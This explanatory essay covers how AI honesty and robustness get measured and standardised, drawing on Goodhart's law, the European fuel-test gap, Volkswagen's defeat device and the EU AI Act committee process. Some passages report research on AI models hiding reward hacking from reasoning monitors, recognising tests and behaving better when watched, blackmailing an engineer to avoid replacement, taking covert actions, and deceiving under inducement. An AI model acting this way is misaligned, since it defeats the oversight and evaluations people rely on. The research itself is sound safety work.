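Restraint and calibration make up most of the study's overall honesty score, and even on that score the models ranked differently depending on the kind of question. Nova Pro came tenth on questions about things that don't exist and first on questions about a value missing from a document. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the former and eleventh on the latter. If a hospital wants an assistant to summarise patients' files, testing it with questions about made-up institutes would reveal little about whether it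 invents missing values.

The labels add some uncertainty. Two people who sorted the responses into four types agreed very well (a kappa of 0.91), but the automatic classifier's agreement with people was only 0.41. On a small sample with human labels, the same four models ranked highest, but in a different order.

Two smaller comparisons also found weak agreement. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares seven measures of how models respond to a user's opinion, and two of the central ones correlated at only 0.51. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tests 12 models on MASK and compares their scores with how often each model won as the impostor in a game of deception. It reports no significant correlation but presents this only as an exploratory result, and skill at deceiving in a game isn't the same as a tendency to lie in an answer.

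The same kind of test can also rank models differently when conditions change. *DecepEval* (2026) pairs neutral tasks with versions that give an agent an inducement to deceive, across 28 professional scenarios. All nine models deceived more with an inducement, and some that had done well in neutral conditions got so much worse that rankings reversed. A standard for honesty would therefore have to specify how strong an inducement to use, and a test with none would be the easiest for a developer to pass.

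Desai and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, from 53 models and 56 benchmarks, although none of their categories is honesty. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently. In one analysis, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a concept did. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, method had more influence than trait. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, since a safety concept may have several parts. Honesty could well be such a concept.

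### One definition now or later

The argument for standardising soon is that companies already publish figures for related properties, and buyers can't easily compare them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and, by late afternoon, 2 per cent. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. After the changes, the older model's rate was nearly five times the new model's, up from about three times. Without the method, a buyer can't tell why the ratio changed or compare the figures with Artificial Analysis's. Even an imperfect common procedure would help, as one did with HbA1c.

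A trial linked HbA1c results to patients' health, but nobody has shown in a comparable way that a model's hallucination rate or MASK score predicts how often it will deceive the people who rely on it. A committee choosing a definition of honesty today would also be tempted to pick what is easy to measure, which is right answers and admissions of ignorance. The standard would then leave out lying, which is much of what people mean by dishonesty, and like the DSM's categories, it could be hard to change.

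A committee can standardise some things without settling what honesty means. It could require developers to publish how many answers were right, partly right, wrong and declined, on which questions and under which instructions. A buyer with A's counts of 60, 20 and 20 can calculate every figure in the table above and decide which one matters. The committee could also standardise a procedure like MASK's under a literal name, such as "contradicts its own neutral answers under pressure". A result reported under that name would remain correct even if researchers later changed their minds about what models believe.

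The drawback is that buyers would get a page of figures instead of one score, and many would want someone to combine them. Şenol and colleagues had to do this for their overall honesty score, weighting restraint at 30 per cent, avoidance of false statements at 45 per cent and calibration at 25 per cent. When they recalculated calibration so that each kind of question counted equally, the model in first place dropped to fourth.

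## What happens to a measure when a certificate depends on it

Suppose a committee picks a test for speech recognisers, and a study shows that recognisers with high scores make fewer mistakes in hospitals. The makers of those recognisers had no particular reason to care about the score. Once hospitals buy only products certified by the test, makers have a reason to raise their scores, and the relationship the study found may not hold for the recognisers they build next.

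Thermometry never had this problem, because the Royal Society's committee did not change the temperature at which steam condenses by recommending steam as a fixed point. Even a dishonest maker, who could have put the wrong numbers on a thermometer, could not have changed that temperature.

### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in monetary policy, and *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces his account. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by steering the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the count that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the counts that the banks had targeted seemed to be the worst affected. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that an observed regularity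 "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark is easiest to find in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), which calls Britain's experience with its new monetary policy "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Goodhart meant the line as a joke and based it on only limited observations. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its better-known wording in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Goodhart also pointed out that the authorities who set a target want to show that people have met it, so they may overlook manipulation. A regulator that has promised the public safe AI through certification would have the same motive.

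Donald Campbell, who had devised the table of traits and methods with Fiske, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the mid-1970s. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

One of Campbell's examples comes from Texarkana, in the United States, where companies taught children who had fallen behind at school and earned more if the children's test scores rose. The companies taught them the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, they argued that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test. Their argument seems similar to Boring's, but most people thought the practice was a scandal. Campbell still believed that achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence, so on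 his view the same test could be valid in some schools but not others.

He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. A little algebra shows more exactly what can go wrong.

### A score with error in it

Let a system's score U be the sum of its true quality V and an error E, which covers everything else that affects the score, such as lucky recordings or practice on similar ones:

U = V + E

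Assume that V and E are independent, that each follows a bell curve, and that each has a mean of zero, so a score of 0 is average. If a system scores u, its expected quality is

expected V = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

To see why, suppose both variances are 1 and a recogniser scores 3. Quality and error vary in the same way, so on average each contributes half of the score, and the expected quality is 1.5. Now suppose that makers start working on the test, some much harder than others, and the variance of the error rises to 4. That error is equivalent to the sum of four independent errors, each with a variance of 1. The score is then the sum of five parts that vary in the same way, so each contributes a fifth of the score on average. Only one of the five is quality, so the expected quality is 0.6.

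*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model and gives the correlation between score and quality as 1/√(1 + var(E)/var(V)). In this example, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.45. A validity study done before the certificate existed would have reported 0.71, and buyers would keep quoting that figure.

With a pass mark of 2, about 8 per cent of recognisers pass at first, and those that pass have an average quality of 1.3. After the error variance rises to 4, about 19 per cent pass, and the average quality of those that pass falls to 0.6. A regulator might welcome the higher pass rate as progress, although the recognisers overall are no better than before.

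### Choosing the best and gaming the test

Top scores overstate quality even when nobody optimises for the test. A hospital that picks the recogniser with a score of 3 should expect a quality of 1.5, because high scorers tend to have been lucky as well as good. If a maker tests 20 equally good versions and submits the one with the best score, that score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, assuming independent errors with a variance of 1. This effect may also explain some of the collapse that Goodhart saw, since each bank had picked the measure of money with the best record.

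Selection alone is fairly harmless in this model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a general version of the formula and notes that if random error were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. In its experiments, which optimised AI models against an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, true quality did not always rise, so random error could not have been the only problem.

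Active gaming changes the error. If every maker trains on similar recordings and gains two points, the ranking stays the same, but a score of 3 now predicts a quality of only 0.5. The pass mark is then too easy to reach, although buyers can still use the scores to compare products. If some makers gain much more than others, the ranking also becomes less accurate.

How bad this gets depends on how extreme the errors can be and on who makes them. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examine what happens among systems above a cut-off score as the cut-off rises. In the case they call benign, quality and error both follow bell curves, and quality varies more than error. The expected quality of these systems then keeps rising, but the correlation between their scores and their quality shrinks towards zero, so small differences among the very best scores mean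 little.

In the other example, very large errors are much more common than in a bell curve, and the worst systems tend to have them. Raising the cut-off then selects for error, and expected quality among the systems that pass falls towards the lowest possible value. In one version, doubling an already high cut-off reduces expected quality to about a quarter. This could happen with certificates if the makers of bad products had the most to gain from gaming the test.

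### Twenty minutes on the rollers

Car makers in Europe had decades to adapt to a test of this kind. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed 20-minute pattern of speeds, covering about six miles. The result gave the car's official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. Governments also based vehicle taxes on the result, according to Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Gap between reported and actual fuel economy higher than ever before*.

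The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with what cars emitted in everyday driving. ICCT (2019) used data on about 1.3 million vehicles in eight countries and found that the gap grew from about 8 per cent for cars sold in 2001 to 39 per cent for those sold in 2017. The table adds a 2014 figure from an earlier edition, as reported in the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT*, and later figures for the replacement test.

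| Year | Laboratory test | Real CO2 emissions above the official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old cycle | 8% |
| 2014 | Old cycle | 38% |
| 2017 | Old cycle | 39% |
| 2018 | New cycle | 8% |
| 2022 | New cycle | 14% |

The gap was harmful mainly because it grew. Drivers and governments could have allowed for a steady gap of 8 per cent, much as doctors could live with the steady error in the older HbA1c results. According to Automotive World, average official emissions fell by 30 per cent between 2001 and 2017, from 170 grams per kilometre to 119. Adding each year's gap back gives about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017, a fall of only 10 per cent.

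Much of this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. A system that switches the engine off when the car is standing still does save fuel, but it saves more in a test with a lot of standing than on a motorway. A carmaker that chooses technology by its effect on the official figure will spend money on systems like that. Drivers' habits also affect the gap in any one year, but they would have had to change enormously to explain an increase from 8 to 39 per cent.

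Volkswagen did break the rules. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) recounts that its engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of this in 2015. The software hid nitrogen oxides from diesel engines, which is a separate problem from the fuel gap. A more repeatable laboratory test would not have exposed it, because the cars ran cleanly in every laboratory. Researchers found the first signs by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

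### A new cycle and a new gap

Europe introduced a new laboratory cycle in 2017. According to Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*, it lasts 30 minutes and covers 14 miles, with higher speeds, harder acceleration and less stopping. Regulators also began testing pollutants such as nitrogen oxides on the road. In a 2017 statement in Brave New Europe's *ICCT*, the ICCT called for road tests of CO2 as well. It added that official US fuel figures were close to what drivers achieved on average, so a large gap was not inevitable.

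The new cycle at first narrowed the gap between official and real emissions, from 33 per cent to 8 per cent in 2018, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024). Over the next four years, however, official emissions fell by 7.3 per cent and real emissions by only 2.3 per cent. By 2022 the gap was about 14 per cent, according to Russel's *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim* (2024), which uses data from more than 160,000 cars.

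Those later figures come from German drivers who volunteer their fuel records, so they don't exactly continue the earlier series, and such drivers may not be typical. But the Government of the Netherlands' *real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025), which uses fuel-card records, a source with different weaknesses, also finds that the gap for petrol and diesel cars has been growing again since 2022.

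Regulators now have a better source than either. The European Commission has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021, and ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2026) analyses readings from about 8 million of them. EU law requires the Commission to find a way to stop the gap between test and road results from growing, and ICCT (2024) expects the meters to make this possible by 2027. A rule would then come ten years after the new test cycle, but it would apply to the gap itself, which carmakers can't reduce by doing better in the laboratory.

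### Penalising what a model writes

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to write a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. Developers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote while reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent during the run.

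If the signs in the solutions fairly indicate the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have reported a great improvement.

This was one small run, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the first run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The reasoning had been useful evidence because nothing in training rewarded the model for making it look good.

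### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen needed engineers to write software that detected emissions tests, but a language model may learn from its training data to tell a test from ordinary use, without anyone intending it.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1, while people scored 0.92. Other experiments that year suggested that models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the engineer in 55.1 per cent of cases where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of cases where it stated that it was in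 a test.

Those percentages don't prove that recognising the test made the model behave better. The model sorted the cases itself, and whatever made a case look real may also have made blackmail more tempting. Apollo Research and OpenAI had stronger evidence about cause and effect. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests. But they also found that mentioning the test in its reasoning made a model less likely to take covert actions, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models noticing the test.

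This is worse for a certificate than random error, because every laboratory that used the same artificial office would get the same reassuring result, and ISO 5725's measures would show excellent agreement. In the government institutes' joint exercise of 2026, only a few of the agents' English answers showed awareness of a simulation, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

### Whether every AI test must decay

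Gasser and colleagues think AI measurement has a more basic problem than bad tests. The people who measure AI systems work among the same companies and incentives that produce the systems, so their measurements are never really independent. A school that teaches to the test needs teachers to work out how, and some will refuse, but when a benchmark feeds into a model's training, the training process finds whatever raises the score without anyone having to understand the test. Gasser and colleagues conclude that AI measurement is useful but inherently unstable, and that every measure will lose its value under enough pressure.

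Some people argue that replacing each failed test with a new one only delays the next failure unless someone also studies how the old one failed. They accept that harder, secret and frequently changing tests are necessary. GPT-4 is a good example of the problem. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into its training data, after which it was hard to tell whether a higher score meant more ability or more familiarity with the questions.

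The argument is convincing for tests that developers train against, but less so for tests in general. Gasser and colleagues write that models adapt while people are evaluating them. But a model's parameters usually don't change during a test, and the score affects later versions only if the developer uses it to train or choose them. Some measures have also survived heavy pressure, and a test seems to last when cheating on it is harder than improving the product. Steelmakers have aimed at Rockwell numbers for a century, and the numbers are still useful, probably because the easiest way to get a better one is usually to make harder steel. Similarly, a long trial tied HbA1c results to patients' health, and patients who want a lower result mostly have to lower their blood sugar.

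The drop in a speech recogniser's accuracy when a known television recording plays nearby is far from meeting that condition, because the maker can train the recogniser on the recording. The errors it makes in a year of hospital dictation come closer to meeting it.

### What a slow committee could write down

Committees need years to agree on a standard, while a developer can train a model on a published test in days. A standard that includes its test recordings will therefore be out of date almost as soon as it appears. But a committee could publish only the method for collecting recordings, and have an independent laboratory hold the recordings and replace them regularly. The laboratory would have to run old and new sets side by side for a while to keep scores from different years comparable. It could publish each set after retiring it, so that a developer who failed could check whether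 the test had been fair.

Keeping the test recordings secret stops makers from memorising the answers, but they can still train on the same kinds of noise. Training of that kind greatly improved an image model's score on patched pictures. Secrecy also doesn't help much if a model can recognise any such recording as part of a test.

A committee could also require developers to keep some signals out of training, as Google does with written reasoning, and to report how many versions they tested before submitting one. Neither rule depends on the details of a particular model, so both could last for years. Checking compliance is harder, because an assessor would need access to training records and a developer could break the first rule by accident, as Google's run shows.

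Monitoring in use probably suits a slow standards process best, because the harm it tracks changes slowly. A wrong drug name in a patient's notes will matter as much in ten years as it does now, whatever software wrote it. Gasser and colleagues cite a NIST report of March 2026 which found that far more effort goes into testing systems before release than into monitoring them afterwards. They also warn that companies may learn to game the monitoring. For instance, a manufacturer that collects its own error reports could make reporting difficult, so hospitals or a regulator would have to hold some of the data.

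Gasser and colleagues want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still works. For the recogniser, that could mean the television test lapses after three years unless its scores still predict errors in hospitals. Committees may resist this because an expired standard leaves companies without a certificate and regulators without a test. The alternative is to keep using the old standard, as Europe did while the fuel gap grew from 8 to 39 per cent.

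Sometimes a smaller correction is enough. The official fuel figure for a plug-in hybrid, which runs on both petrol and electricity, depends on the share of driving that the rules assume is electric. Regulators changed how they calculate that share without replacing the laboratory cycle, and the Government of the Netherlands expects this to shrink the gap for these cars. A robustness standard could allow for a similar correction, which an agency would update from hospitals' error records while the committee worked on the next edition.

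## Who decides the definition and the pass mark

Before anyone can revise a robustness test or correct its scores, people have to agree on what "robustness" covers and what score passes. Standards bodies decide both by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned.

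Suppose a committee proposes that a certified speech recogniser may lose up to ten points of average accuracy in noise. A group representing people with speech impairments objects because the software would fail them far more often than the average suggests. The committee has to keep negotiating only if it treats the group as an important interest. Otherwise, it can go ahead and still report a consensus. The pass mark therefore depends on who takes part and whose objections the others take seriously.

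Agreement of this kind shows that the interested parties can accept a text. That is a good reason to respect a pass mark, but weak evidence on a factual question, such as whether a system's performance in artificial fog predicts its performance in real fog.

The need for agreement may also lead committees to leave thresholds open. Members who want a threshold of 8 points and members who want 25 can all accept a requirement that each organisation choose and justify its own, as in the international robustness draft. Differences between products are another reason not to set a single number.

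Standards bodies reach consensus in different ways. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, contrast ISO's strict voting procedures and rules on balanced representation with the "rough consensus" of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical rules for the internet. Around the 1980s, small groups of companies also began writing standards on their own, and they worked faster because they consulted fewer interests.

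### Who sits on the European committee

In Europe, the European Commission starts the process by requesting a standard. Experts in JTC 21 write a draft, which then goes to a public enquiry where anyone can comment through a national standards body. Those national bodies normally then hold a Formal Vote, so the experts who write the text don't adopt it themselves. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request, and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Only a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity.

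People disagree about who dominates the drafting. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes independent experts and civil society as outnumbered and underfunded. It draws on social media, public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in the work. The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

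Counting self-employed consultants as independents might explain part of the difference, since they may have large companies as clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. Outsiders can't currently check who those clients are, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The number of experts also doesn't show how much time each can spend on the work. The EU pays the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only on AI. But groups outside big business have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

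The Commission considers it reasonable for companies to play a central role, because they have the technical knowledge and will have to apply the standards. It rejects using its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules for standard-setting, arguing that they would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a fair reason not to ban those companies, but it is not a reason to let their experts withhold whom they work for.

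### The timetable and the missing robustness standard

The European Commission had drafted its request by December 2022, well before the AI Act became law. The *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already mentioned accuracy and robustness. The table shows what has happened since and when the rules for high-risk systems will now apply.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
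| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a faster procedure |
| 29 May 2026 | The Council and Parliament adopt a law that postpones the high-risk rules |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC adopts EN 18286, on quality management |
| 4 August 2026 | Separate projects on accuracy and robustness begin |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 |
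| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses listed in the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The second deadline was August 2025 according to European Parliament Research, but August 2026 according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21's secretariat. The later date seems more likely, because the slides date from September 2025 and describe the deadline as still to come. Most of the standards were not ready by either date. The law that postponed the high-risk rules cites the missing standards as one of its reasons.

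The secretariat says the standards are late because they are complex and the first of their kind, many of the experts are new to drafting, and consensus takes time. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. Under the plan in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the Formal Vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

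Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported that the decision met strong opposition from the specialists involved and that critics thought it broke CEN and CENELEC's own rules. The two organisations called the measures exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. Even so, if a patients' group found a serious fault in a robustness test during the enquiry, it might have to wait for the next edition while companies used the test.

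The committee has changed where robustness fits in its plans. The draft trustworthiness standard, prEN 18229, originally had two parts, the second covering accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that by July 2026 the committee had split the first part into three, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The sheet no longer lists a part on accuracy or robustness. Both came back as separate projects, with accuracy as Part 4 in DIN's listing and robustness as Part 5.

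DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both projects, two days after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The committee had worked on both subjects before, but Europe still has no agreed text on how to test a speech recogniser's robustness or what the pass mark should be.

European Parliament Research reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models (such as the large language models behind chatbots) and was referring companies to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

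### What the first standard checks

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* confirms that the Official Journal has cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records that an organisation uses to make sure its products meet its requirements.

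The company behind the X-ray program that loses 23 points of accuracy on older patients might have a written procedure for choosing thresholds, a manager who approves them, and a file of test results. An assessor can confirm all this without measuring any property of the program. A competitor whose program loses only two points might have the same procedures and get the same certificate.

Such a standard can still be useful. If the file exists, an authority investigating the company can find the 23-point drop in it. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, welcomes it for turning legal requirements into processes that people can verify. But the citation can't create a presumption that the X-ray program is robust enough, because a different article of the Act covers robustness.

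The Commission assesses standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of products, not the competence or resources of the company, tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A quality management standard fits the first criterion poorly, but the Act requires providers to have a quality management system, which probably explains why the Commission accepted such a standard.

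A European robustness standard could fail the last criterion if it let each company choose its own threshold, as the international draft does. The committee could reply that a choice isn't arbitrary if the company has to justify it. The Commission would then have to decide whether a justification for 25 points is enough.

Some evidence suggests that the Commission looks at substance. It reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were. It also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, in place of a European one, because that standard's approach to risk differs fundamentally from the Act's.

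### What the Ombudsman asked for

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read harmonised standards that have legal effects.

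The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished standard, and that the 2024 ruling therefore doesn't extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had not yet ruled on access to such documents or to lists of participants.

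European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with holding the standards bodies accountable and reviewing the substance of their work. But she also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. She announced these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

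Confidential committee minutes can make a standard harder to challenge as well as harder to trust. Someone who wants to challenge a robustness test needs to know why the committee chose it. The members may have chosen artificial fog because they compared it with real fog and found a good match, in which case a critic can examine the comparison, or they may have chosen it because it was cheap. The published standard may not show which reason applied, and critics can't read the minutes that might.

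### Borrowed authority

Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies present their own evaluations as if they were standards. People trust standards partly because experts and affected groups have deliberated over them, but a company can write a benchmark alone and release it when it likes. In other fields, they write, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it, whereas in AI the evaluations came first and have taken the place of standards. Because there is so little agreement about which evaluations are appropriate, a company can choose those that suit it.

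Abdu and Jacobs give the example of testimony to the US Senate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who compared AI with cars and aeroplanes and said that the science of testing AI was still in its infancy. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation and giving industry's technical experts a central role in it. Amodei's description of the science could still be accurate, and the weak agreement among safety benchmarks supports it.

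The European record partly supports their contrast. JTC 21's drafts must go through an enquiry and a review by the Commission, which company benchmarks don't have to do. But the only standard with legal force so far contains no agreed robustness test, so a company that wants to show its product is robust still has to choose its own evaluation. The faster procedure also means that a European standard could carry the authority of consensus after less deliberation than the word suggests.

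Their advice that standards should come before evaluations needs more qualification. The Royal Society's committee could recommend steam because people had already compared it with boiling water. A committee that wrote a robustness standard before anyone had compared robustness tests would be guessing. Abdu and Jacobs do want experts to test how they turn concepts into measures. They also doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the political problems, and doing so might simply give a bad test more authority.

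### Whether a committee may set the pass mark

Other critics accept that committees deliberate but say they have no mandate to make AI policy. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Euronews (2025) that handing public policymaking on AI to a private body is "deeply problematic" because standards are implementing requirements on fundamental rights for the first time.

The Act requires the X-ray program to have an "appropriate level" of robustness. Choosing 25 points rather than 8 means accepting more missed fractures among older patients in return for having the program sooner or more cheaply. Critics think people accountable to voters should decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable, rather than the unelected members of JTC 21.

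The Commission defends this arrangement by saying that Europe has used it since 1985, with laws that state the essential requirements and standards that fill in the technical details. Toy standards also involve judgements about how much risk to a child is acceptable. National governments and the European Parliament can object formally to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

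The weak point is the division between law and technical detail, because a pass mark is both a technical detail and a decision about how much protection the law gives people. The Commission says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets its legal objectives. If officials treat the pass mark as purely technical, no elected body will have considered it unless someone objects.

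The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Under common specifications, a public authority would set the pass mark, though the Commission would need much of the same industry expertise to write them.

The European record suggests that manufacturers may set their own pass marks for robustness, a different worry from the one the critics stress. No committee has yet imposed a pass mark, and JTC 21 never will if it follows the international draft. Each manufacturer would then decide how many errors are acceptable for its own product. That would be harder to defend than a committee's decision, because the manufacturer profits from a lenient threshold.

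### A definition people can challenge

Defenders of standards can answer that the usual alternative to a committee's definition is a company's, which is worse because people can read and dispute a written standard, and everyone who uses it reports the same thing. OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in a launch post within a day, but a standards body could not quietly change a published definition.

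Europe gives the first claim some support. The Greek standards body hosts CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that became EN 18286, on its website, so people outside the committee could study it before it was final. Anyone may comment in an enquiry, and the 2024 ruling gives the public access to standards once they have legal effect. But the right to submit comments is less useful when the committee can postpone dealing with them until the next edition.

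The second claim has no support from Europe yet, because EN 18286 produces no scores to compare. The robustness part would produce comparable scores if it fixed the recordings and the way of calculating the drop, but not if it left both to the manufacturer. With comparable scores, a hospital could compare two recognisers even if it disagreed with the definition.

The rules for the committees may change. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes a Commission proposal to replace the regulation that governs European standards. In December 2026, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) called for small firms to have a stronger voice under it. Lawmakers could also use the new regulation to make committees publish their members' employers and their reasons for choosing a test or a threshold.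 Companies might then speak less freely in meetings, but a hospital or a patients' group could challenge the published reasons.
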